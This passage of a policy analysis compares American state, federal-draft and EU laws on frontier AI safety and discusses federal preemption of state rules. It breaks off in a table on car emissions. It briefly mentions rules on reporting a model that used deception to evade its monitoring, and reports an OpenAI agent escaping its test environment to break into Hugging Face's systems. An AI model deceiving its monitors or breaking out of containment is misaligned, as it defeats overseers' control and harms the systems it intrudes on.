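California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed in 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. The table compares these laws with the EU's AI Act and the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026. The EU act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so the EU also has a code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply.

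| | California | New York | Illinois | Federal draft (June 2026) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26, if the developer's revenue exceeds $50 million | Over 10^25, or chosen by the Commission |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
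| Outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, by licensed auditors | Not in the Act; the code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Official can block a dangerous model | No | No | No | No | Yes |

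The four American texts share a definition of a frontier model. The EU presumes that a model is risky enough for safety duties at a tenth of the computing power used in that definition, so the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have those duties in Europe and none under the American texts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and industry frameworks by the think tank CSIS, found that the EU's rules also cover a broader range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. The American bills cover only weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and serious crimes by models without proper supervision, and they count only disasters above a high threshold of deaths or damage.

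The federal draft exempts every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the state laws use revenue only to decide which developers have the heavier duties. A well-funded start-up with no customers could therefore train a frontier model and have no duties under the draft, though California would still require a report when the start-up released the model.

The texts differ little on safety frameworks. The American texts require a large developer to publish how it decides that a model is too dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model from theft, and who inside the company is responsible. CSIS found the same core in all nine frameworks it compared, including a proposal by Anthropic and the voluntary commitments that 20 AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024.

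Incident reporting rules are easier to compare because their deadlines are numbers. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The Future of Privacy Forum, which compared the federal draft with the state laws provision by provision, notes that both of the draft's deadlines mirror California's. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California's deadlines therefore match the federal draft's rather than those of the other two states, the opposite of what one would expect if the level of government determined the content.

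The texts split differently on audits. Illinois and the federal draft require them, while California and New York, in its final text, ask developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. CSIS shows that both states came close to requiring outside evaluations. New York's bill originally included the requirement, but legislators removed it in the face of fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Neither legislature's powers had changed, so the reason for dropping the requirements must be political.

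All the texts except New York's protect employees who report dangers. The federal draft prohibits retaliation. California and Illinois also require frontier developers to tell staff about their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously.

### Comparing the penalties

The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal penalties may be weaker than the states'. The federal draft counts each day of a violation separately, which appears to limit the penalty for a continuing violation to $1 million a day, whereas state officials might allege several violations for the same day. But the federal penalty could be higher for some failures. If a developer publishes its framework a month late, the federal maximum is about $30 million, while a California court that treated the delay as a single violation could impose no more than $1 million.

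Both figures are much smaller than the European one. For a company with worldwide sales of $50 billion a year, 3% is $1.5 billion, or fifty times the federal maximum for the month's delay. A company might rationally ignore the American fines if complying meant postponing a profitable model, though it would also have to consider lawsuits and its reputation.

The EU's size may partly explain its larger fine, since a company can't easily abandon a market of about 450 million people. But California's legislature had already passed much larger penalties than those in SB 53. SB 1047's maximum fines started at about $10 million, and the bill also required yearly audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A year later, SB 53, with the same senator as lead author, dropped all three. The two Californian texts differ more from each other than SB 53 does from the federal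 draft.

### Where the federal wording came from

Bullock found that parts of the federal draft copied SB 53 almost word for word. The borrowed provisions include a safety framework that developers must review every year and a rule that they publish any important change to it within 30 days. The draft also follows California in having officials recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

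Some companies wanted Congress to base federal law on state laws. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework called for "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would codify recent and pending state laws, as Khan reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This proposal would keep the content of those laws for the time being and mainly change which government enacts it.

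The drafters still changed several definitions. The state laws count a disaster as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage come from a single incident, and the federal draft left out that condition. If a model helped a hundred poisoners kill one person each, the killings might therefore count as catastrophic under the draft but not under the state laws. The draft was narrower elsewhere because it omitted a rule in the state laws that may require a developer to report a model that used deception to evade its monitoring.

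Seven weeks later, the sponsors replaced the draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which reversed much of this. The bill restored the single-incident condition and the reporting of deceptive models, and cut the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois. It also added a register of large developers and their owners, similar to programmes in those two states, which the June draft had left out. It removed the revenue exemption for the basic duties. The federal text thus moved from California's position on the deadline to New York's, although the level of government setting it stayed the same.

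The legislatures borrowed from each other and from the companies, so the similarity of their texts is weaker evidence about whether the level of government matters than if five legislatures had reached the same answer independently. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while the strictest failed. The enacted laws therefore look alike partly because governors and lobbyists blocked the bills that differed. The copying does show, more narrowly, that drafters can move a duty from one level of government to another without redesigning it.

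The most visible sign that the FRONTIER Act is a federal bill is its repeated reference to models and companies "in interstate or foreign commerce", which it includes because Congress needs a constitutional basis for regulating them. A state could delete those words and enact most of the remaining duties unchanged.

### Federal texts that disagree

Bills in the same Congress differ from one another far more than SB 53 differs from the June draft. The table compares the draft with its successors and with the two bills that appeared in late 2026, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.

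| | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the developer | Licensed private auditors | Licensed private auditors | Private auditors | Private auditors | Government staff inside the company |
| Government can block a dangerous model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval needed before every release | No | No | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government standards |
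| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act of July sorts developers into three groups. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on each release and report safety incidents. Large developers, which have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must have a licensed auditor judge at least every six months whether their precautions are good enough.

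A company with a weak safety framework could pass the yearly audit by doing the little it promised. The licensed auditor, by contrast, would have to say whether those promises were adequate, and would also examine how the company uses its models internally.

Unlike the June draft, the July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensed auditor that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's order would bind affiliates and, unless it provided otherwise, cover modified versions of the model, so a developer couldn't avoid it by slightly retraining the model.

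The two December bills go further, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement amounts to a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. The draft would also let CAISI limit the growth of models' capabilities. CAISI could restrict the inputs to development, such as computing power, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

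An example makes the effect of these differences easier to see. Suppose a developer wants to release a new model next week, but its tests leave it unclear whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

- Under California's SB 53, the company would publish its risk assessment and could go ahead, as long as it followed its own safety framework.
- Under the June draft it could do the same, although a licensed auditor would later comment on its precautions.
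- Under the July FRONTIER Act it could go ahead unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, which unclear tests might not support.
- Under the MONITOR Act it would have to wait for approval.
- Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already have tested the model, and the Secretary could block it.

The state law and the mildest federal text lead to nearly the same result. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, differs sharply from a bill that members of the same Congress introduced in July. In an uncertain case, one bill puts the burden on the government to find a danger, while the other makes the company wait. The bills differ on how much weight to give an unproven risk, and federal authority doesn't settle that question.

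People even disagreed about how strict the July bill was. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praising it as "light-touch". Both descriptions are defensible because the bill places heavy requirements on a handful of companies, while almost everyone else has no duties under it.

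Events also affected the content. Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, already a sponsor of the bill, pushed for new language on containing models after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent was meant to stay in a test environment. The incident gave Subramanyam a reason to want a stricter rule, but it didn't make federal law more or less suitable than state law.

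This comparison does not prove that Congress could enact each of these texts, because the federal ones are all proposals and a member can propose almost anything. The three enacted American laws are light and the European one is stricter, which would fit a theory that larger jurisdictions regulate more strictly. With so few laws, the pattern would also fit many other theories, including a difference between European and American politics. The best evidence against a fixed link between size and strictness is SB 1047, which a state legislature passed, but the governor vetoed it.

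LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the July bill, which would have overridden some state laws. The revised version dropped the override, and so far Trahan is promoting it without Obernolte, her Republican partner, though she says they are still talking. That suggests the override helped hold the coalition together. However, the SAFE AI Act leaves stronger state laws alone and has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, which shows that a strict federal bill without preemption can attract some support from both parties.

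### A legal definition of acceptable risk

The July FRONTIER Act states the trade-off between innovation and catastrophe more directly than the other texts. It asks the licensed auditors whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In the notation of the break-even test, if B is the benefit of the model, p is the probability that it causes a catastrophe and L is the loss, the precautions are acceptable when

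B > p × L

Nothing in this definition depends on Congress. California could adopt the same inequality, and so could the EU.

The definition has a flaw as a standard. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $100 billion and has an expected catastrophic loss of $40 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that would halve that loss is clearly worth having, since it saves $20 billion. But the benefits already outweigh the risk without the safeguard, so the definition doesn't seem to require it. A better rule would also require checking whether any further precaution would reduce the expected loss by more than it costs, as the break-even test does for each stricter version of a standard.

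The definition could also give odd results for very useful models. If a model's benefits were large enough, its developer could accept a substantial chance of mass deaths and still pass, much like the planner in Jones's model with log utility. Auditors have no reliable way to calculate p, so they would probably judge whether the company's precautions look reasonable compared with those of its competitors.

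The same definition could be used in other jurisdictions, but state and federal auditors might apply it differently because it leaves open whose benefits count. Californian officials who counted only benefits to Californians might be more lenient, since the state gets a larger share of the developers' jobs and tax payments than of the risk.

### Splitting up the rule-maker's job

The texts also show that "who should decide" is more than one question, because one government can write a rule while another enforces it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could choose to receive the incident reports that developers send to the federal government, and could sue a developer that broke the reporting rules. The federal attorney general could intervene, and a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold. This arrangement might appeal to someone who trusts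 Congress to write the standard but doubts that the Commerce Department would apply it.

In the European Union, the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in a package known as the digital omnibus. The package would move supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, chiefly where a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model. It would also postpone the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months.

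The change of supervisor would not alter companies' duties, and the delay would not alter who supervises them, so the European Parliament and the member states could accept either without the other, at least as a matter of drafting. But the Commission linked the two politically by putting them into a single package meant to reduce the burden on companies. Neither part was aimed at the safety duties for the most capable models.

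Some measures are available at only one level of government. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. California couldn't have done that, because the federal government controls exports. If the best response to a dangerous model is to keep it from foreigners, only the federal government can make the rule. The duties in the tables aren't restricted to one level in this way. States, a national government and the EU have each written rules on frameworks and incident reports, and a state legislature has voted for nearly all the other duties, including audits, large fines and a ban on releasing some models. The main exception is limits on the growth of capabilities, which are new at every level.

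### The strictness that officials would add later

Much of a law's strictness depends on the officials who carry it out. The July FRONTIER Act would have given a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing the auditors. The Under Secretary could use those rules to make companies prove that their models are safe, or could accept a few pages of general promises. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but could not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might need less computing power than the law assumes, and the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover it.

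The stricter bills depend on discretion too. An agency under the MONITOR Act might approve every model within a day. The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI to limit the growth of capabilities but not require it to. The Secretary's emergency powers under that bill would begin almost immediately, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and several generations of models would probably appear before evaluators began work.

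State laws leave similar room for differences in enforcement. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three laws could still produce different behaviour if one state checked the frameworks carefully and the others simply filed them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reviews the first year of SB 53 and stresses that California still has choices to make in implementing it, with consequences well beyond the state. One such choice is how to treat documents as thin as xAI's.

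The federal government also demands more in practice than its statutes do. The White House's order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary system for testing models before release, and CSIS lists agreements between CAISI and five developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. By December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's approval system as in effect formalizing what the Trump administration was already doing. They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The federal government may already have more influence over whether a model is released than either California or Illinois, but a comparison of enacted laws alone would not show this, because both states regulate frontier developers by statute and Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law.

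## Preemption clauses and court rulings that join the two questions

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, its preemption clause will determine what happens to state laws. The clause could remove state rules without replacing them, remove only the rules that a federal one replaces, suspend a whole category of rules for a fixed time, or leave stricter state rules in place. Each option affects both who decides the rules and what developers have to do.

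### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The bill offered no federal rules in their place. In the Senate, according to *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), supporters renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", added exceptions, cut it to five years and applied it only to states that accepted new money from the federal broadband programme. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

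The margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. The vote doesn't show how many senators wanted strict AI rules and how many just wanted to protect their own states' laws.

The moratorium would have stopped states from writing AI-specific rules without giving the job to anyone else. Developers would have had no AI-specific duties under state law, but they would still have had to obey "generally applicable" laws, which apply to AI as they do to any other technology. A state could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot, for example. Bullock notes that most supporters didn't defend this as the right amount of regulation, but said that Congress would write federal rules later. He thinks Congress should ban state rules without replacing them only after it has decided that nobody should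 regulate the subject, as it did for airline fares in 1978.

Senate procedure also links the two questions. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. When Bullock wrote, Republicans would have needed seven Democratic votes to pass preemption outside a budget bill, so they had to offer some federal AI policy in exchange. The Senate draft that Stan described in September 2026 paired preemption with a power to block unsafe models.

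### Matching preemption to the federal rule

Bullock proposes that preemption should cover the same subjects as the federal rules that come with it. If Congress protected AI whistleblowers and made frontier developers publish safety information, it could displace the two sections of California's SB 53 that do those things, but it shouldn't use the same bill to displace state laws on self-driving cars. He also wants preemption to expire quickly. He wrote in November 2025 that even three years may be too long, because three years earlier OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

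This design gives Congress authority over a subject only once Congress has regulated it, but it sets no minimum for how strict the federal rule must be. Congress could displace every state transparency law by requiring developers to publish one page a year about safety, because the federal and state rules would cover the same subject. In a response to the Great American AI Act that Roll Call quoted, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, asked for more: "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". Applying his condition requires comparing how much protection the federal and state rules give.

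Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed that Congress set transparency rules slightly stricter than the states' in exchange for displacing state laws on other subjects, namely algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Bullock takes no position on whether the trade is good, but he likes that it names the categories, though he finds "mental health" much too broad.

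The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 came close to Bullock's design. Its sponsors had spent seven weeks narrowing the preemption in their June draft, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Another release there describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, the subjects on which the bill imposed duties.

One provision of Representative Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) reached further into state law. Nobody could sue a licensed auditor under federal or state law over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception was a federal claim for death or serious injury, in which the victim would have to show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This would take a decision away from state courts and lower the standard of care, because a careless auditor would pay nothing. Congress could have moved such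 lawsuits to federal court and kept ordinary negligence as the test.

### A three-year bar and a floor

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted generally applicable laws and laws about what happens after a model is deployed. A document from Trahan's office, which Roll Call summarized, said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The bill would also displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarks.

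Congress would therefore have written the rules on AI development, state attorneys general would have helped enforce them, and states would have continued to regulate how people use AI.

Hashim and colleagues found that all three main federal bills of late 2026 set a floor, which lets both the federal government and the states set standards. Weaker state laws don't matter much under this design, because a developer that meets a federal deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident also meets California's 15 days. But sometimes neither law is clearly stronger. Federal law might require a thorough audit every year, while a state might require a narrower one every three months. A clause that protected only "stronger" state laws would make a judge decide which audit does more good. A clause that protected every state law that developers can obey alongside the federal one would avoid that problem,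 but they would have to pay for both audits.

Much depends on the preemption clause. Suppose a state requires frontier developers to have two outside audits a year and publish a summary of their training data. Congress requires one audit a year, except under the moratorium, when it requires nothing.

| Design | State audit law | State training-data law | What a frontier developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
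| Moratorium | Blocked | Blocked | Neither |
| Matched preemption | Blocked | In force | One audit and a data summary |
| Three-year bar | Blocked | Blocked | One audit |
| Floor | In force | In force | Two audits and a data summary |

The federal requirement is identical in the last three rows, yet the developer's duties differ in all of them.

### How much the three-year bar would have displaced

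Two lawyers who both want Congress to act disagree about how much the June clause preempts. Bullock called its preemption sweeping. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, replied in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that it was extremely narrow.

Bullock's argument starts from the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption law uses. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with a connection to AI. But he thinks it is broader than the wording of the federal law on junk email, which displaces only state laws that expressly regulate the subject. He expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, not its stated subject. A law that companies could obey only by changing how they train a model would then be preempted, even if it was written as a rule about deployment.

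He relies on the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from animals too weak to walk, and argued that this was a rule about sales. The Court rejected that argument because accepting it would let any state regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked.

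Chilson says Bullock leaves out the word "model". Bullock often writes about laws regulating "AI development", but the clause covers only the development of AI models. The draft defined a model as the set of numbers, or weights, that a machine learns from training data. A chatbot or a hiring tool is a system that contains a model. The draft expressly preserved state laws on systems, products and services that contain models. Most state AI laws regulate these, so Chilson thinks most would survive.

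Colorado's SB 189 is a good test case because Bullock says the clause would almost certainly displace it, and Chilson says this is almost certainly wrong. The law covers technology that processes personal data to make or guide important decisions about people, and it places duties on both those who develop the technology and those who use it.

- An employer buys software to screen job applicants. It trains nothing, so on Chilson's reading its duties survive. They probably survive on Bullock's too, unless the employer could comply only by getting somebody to retrain the model.
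- A software company builds a screening tool on a model that it rents from a frontier developer. Chilson would call this building a system, which Colorado could still regulate. Bullock would ask whether the company could comply through filters and product design, or only through changes to the model's training.
- Another company trains its own small model to score applications. It is developing a model under the draft's definition. If Colorado ordered it to retrain a biased model before selling it, both readings would probably displace the order. If Colorado made it warn customers about the tool's limits, the exemption for activities after deployment would probably protect the rule.

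Chilson seems right that much of SB 189 would survive, and a court can displace part of a law and leave the rest. But he underestimates how many companies the clause would protect. He describes model development as something a few companies do at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, but the definition he quotes has no minimum size, and many ordinary companies train their own small models.

Bullock is less certain about laws on chatbots and children. He says the clause might displace those that a company could satisfy only through training. Chilson responds by citing Idaho's law, which an operator can obey through account settings, output filters and procedures for users in crisis. In *US Federal*, the law firm DLA Piper likewise expected laws on companion bots to remain unaffected, but thought the three state frontier laws might be affected.

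Both men agree that the draft's clause would preempt the state frontier laws, so their dispute is mostly about everyday uses of AI. It matters little for catastrophic risk except through politics. Bullock thinks most safety groups that opposed the draft would stop opposing it if an amendment limited the clause to the frontier laws. Unless the clause was amended this way, members of Congress would have had to vote on the bargain without knowing how much state law they were giving up.

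### Clauses that depend on how strict a state law is

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to displace state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Under this wording, a state's authority to regulate could depend on how strict its rules were, so a court would have to judge the content of the rules before deciding who may regulate.

Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* explains why the phrase would be hard to apply. The phrase comes from constitutional cases about interstate trade, in which judges weigh a state law's burdens against its benefits. The White House proposal includes burdens on AI development and use but not benefits. Read literally, it could displace a state law that cost developers $1 billion and prevented $20 billion of harm.

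The White House framework would also have preserved "generally applicable" laws, another phrase that preemption statutes haven't used before. Just Security gives the example of a state law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. Such a law enforces an ordinary ban on discrimination, but its text applies specifically to AI. The framework leaves unclear whether a law's purpose or its text determines if it is generally applicable.

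### Why preemption has to regulate companies

The Constitution limits Congress's power to tell states not to legislate. A 1992 federal law prohibited states from authorizing sports betting. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck it down because Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one. The Court rejected the argument that the law was ordinary preemption. It held that preemption requires a federal law that regulates private actors, either by restricting what they do or by giving them a right. The ban on authorizing betting did neither because it only instructed the states.

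Most of the federal AI bills easily pass this test because they place duties on developers. The moratorium is less certain to pass because its text ordered states and set no rule for companies. However, the Court in *Murphy* approved of the similarly worded airline law of 1978 because that law in effect gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control. A court could likewise read the moratorium as giving companies a right to build and sell AI without AI-specific state rules.

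That reading would probably lead courts to uphold the moratorium, but it depends on treating the moratorium as a substantive rule. Supporters could not easily argue in court that the moratorium gave companies a federal right to be free from regulation while telling the public that it only settled which government should regulate.

Tying the ban to broadband money avoids much of the difficulty, because Congress can offer states money on conditions that it could not impose directly. But a state could refuse the money and keep its laws. The measure was meant to end the patchwork of state laws, but it might have left AI rules in place only in the states that could afford to turn down the grant, which would be a new patchwork.

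### What states may do before Congress acts

Even without a federal law, the Constitution's Commerce Clause restricts state laws that interfere with trade between states. Courts call this restriction the dormant Commerce Clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so the law mostly affects farms elsewhere.

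The Supreme Court upheld it, rejecting the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. A state still may not favour its own companies over outsiders or directly regulate transactions that have nothing to do with the state. Neither limit is much of a threat to the frontier laws, since they treat Californian and other developers alike and cover companies that do business in the state.

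An essay in Lawfare argues that *Ross* doesn't fit AI. A pork producer can keep some pigs in larger pens for the Californian market, but a lab doesn't train a separate model for each state, so a state that changes how a model is trained changes the product for the whole country. This is a serious argument against a state law that dictates how to train a model, but a much weaker one against SB 53, because a company can publish a safety framework and report incidents without altering the model.

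A majority of the justices in *Ross* also kept the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Three justices thought judges were not equipped to weigh economic costs against a moral benefit such as kinder treatment of pigs.

A judge applying *Pike* to AI safety would use something like the break-even test, but might count only the benefits to the state that passed the law. Suppose the $30 billion standard from the earlier examples cuts the yearly probability of extinction by 30 in a million. At $13 million a life, that is worth about $130 billion to the country, but only about $15 billion to a state with 11.5% of the population. If the judge counted only local benefits, the burden would be twice the benefit, even though the country as a whole gains more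 than four times what it pays. The law might still survive, because the burden must be "clearly excessive", which is hard to show. The existing frontier laws probably cost far too little to be struck down on this basis.

*Ross* and *National Meat* both involved California sales bans in the same industry. California won *Ross*, where Congress had not legislated, and lost *National Meat*, where it had. State AI laws are therefore much safer from a constitutional challenge now than they would be if Congress passed a law with a broad preemption clause.

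### Preemption that Congress doesn't write down

Congress can displace state law without a clause that says so. If a company cannot obey both a federal and a state law, the federal law prevails. Courts also recognize field preemption, in which they conclude that Congress regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. This ties authority directly to content, because the more Congress regulates, the more state law it may displace by accident. But courts usually define the field narrowly. Federal law on nuclear safety, for instance, left many state laws about nuclear plants in force.

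A detailed licensing system for frontier models could displace state safety rules in this way, unless Congress clearly said otherwise. Anyone who wants both strict federal rules and strong state laws therefore needs the federal law to include an explicit clause preserving the states' authority.

Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, suggests that a much milder bill could also lead to field preemption. The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would have CAISI help federal agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this would let the agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation. That seems doubtful, because voluntary practices bind nobody and, after *Murphy*, a court would look for a federal law that restricts companies or gives them rights.

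Jung also describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would displace state laws conflicting with its provisions. The Constitution already does nearly the same thing. States could keep any rule that doesn't conflict, so the draft would do less to end the patchwork than its stated aim implies.

### The executive order and the lawsuits

After Congress failed to pass a moratorium, President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. The order, which he signed in December 2025, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Agencies can displace state law only with powers Congress has given them.

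The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department did so on 9 January 2026. Jung reports, however, that by late June the Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state laws or its notice cutting those states off from some broadband funds. The Federal Communications Commission was still waiting for that list, after which it was supposed to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission had missed its deadline for a statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws.

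The task force's first success came in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April to block the Colorado AI Act, a law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement completely. By July the state had replaced the Act with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business.

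Colorado thus kept its authority and changed its rule. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but the Act already had many critics. Because the state stopped defending the law quickly, the result is weak evidence about what the Constitution allows. Jung adds that the Justice Department relied on a private company to bring the case, that the department would find it harder to sue alone, and that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time.

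A Minnesota law bans AI tools that turn a picture of someone into a realistic nude image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of the company.

On 4 September the judge refused to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did so mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win in the end. The company appealed the same day.

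xAI's argument in Minnesota is that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which binds Congress as well as the states. If the company wins on that ground, Congress couldn't pass the same ban either. A ruling that a state law burdens interstate trade would leave Congress free to enact it word for word. The task force's instructions cover both kinds of challenge, because they mention interstate commerce, conflicts with federal rules and anything "otherwise unlawful". A victory for the task force would therefore not always be a victory for national rules over state ones.

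### Moving authority without changing the rules

Congress can give states the authority to regulate without specifying what their rules should contain. It did nearly this for insurance in 1945, when it declared that states should continue regulating the industry, and the Supreme Court upheld the law the next year. A similar law for AI could leave every decision about tests, audits and fines to the states and protect their rules from challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, though not from challenges based on free speech.

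After *Murphy*, Congress has to impose a duty on companies or give them a right when it takes authority away from the states. Every valid preemption clause therefore settles part of what the standards should be, even if it only lets companies do as they like.

Congress could come closest to changing only who sets the standards by copying the state rules into federal law and preempting the state versions. Developers' duties would initially stay the same, although the enforcers might differ and states could no longer tighten the rules. But the state laws differ on reporting deadlines and outside audits, so Congress would first have to choose which provisions to copy.

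## How past technologies settled who decides and what is required

Congress has come close to copying a state's rules before. The first federal limits on exhaust from new cars followed limits that California had set, and Congress then stopped every other state from writing its own. This is one of six cases in which Congress decided both who would regulate an industry and what the rules would require. The order of the two decisions varied from case to case.

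| Case | Settled first | Federal rule compared with state rules |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1935 | Who decides, partly by court rulings | Filled a gap after courts struck down state rules |
| Nuclear power, 1946 onwards | Who decides on safety | No state safety rules to displace |
| Car emissions, 1965 and 1967 | What the rules require | Similar at first, then mostly weaker than California's |
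| Airline fares and routes, 1978 | What the rules require | Weaker, because Congress chose competition |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Both together | Strict, though many of the state rules were still bills |
| Labels on genetically modified food, 2016 | Who decides, with details left for later | Much weaker |

### Car emissions

California set the country's first limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from car exhausts in 1964, for 1966 models. The limits roughly halved emissions compared with an uncontrolled car, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case nobody else needed to follow. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own, as Fu and Phillips-Robins describe.

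A 1965 law let the federal government set emission standards for new cars, and the government adopted much the same limits as California's for 1968 models. Congress did not expressly forbid states to set their own standards until 1967. This is the clearest case of legislators taking the two questions separately, but the separation was imperfect because the main argument for the 1965 law was already that differing state rules would be unmanageable for manufacturers.

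In 1967 a House committee removed an exemption for California, and the full House restored it by a wide margin, according to Stanford University's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues 50-year struggle*. The exemption let California set stricter vehicle emissions limits if it got a federal waiver each time. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly, so manufacturers faced two standards rather than the one they wanted or the 51 they had feared.

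The limits for new passenger cars, in grams per mile, show how the two rule-makers differed.

| Model year | Hydrocarbons: federal / California | Carbon monoxide: federal / California | Nitrogen oxides: federal / California |
|---|---|---|---|
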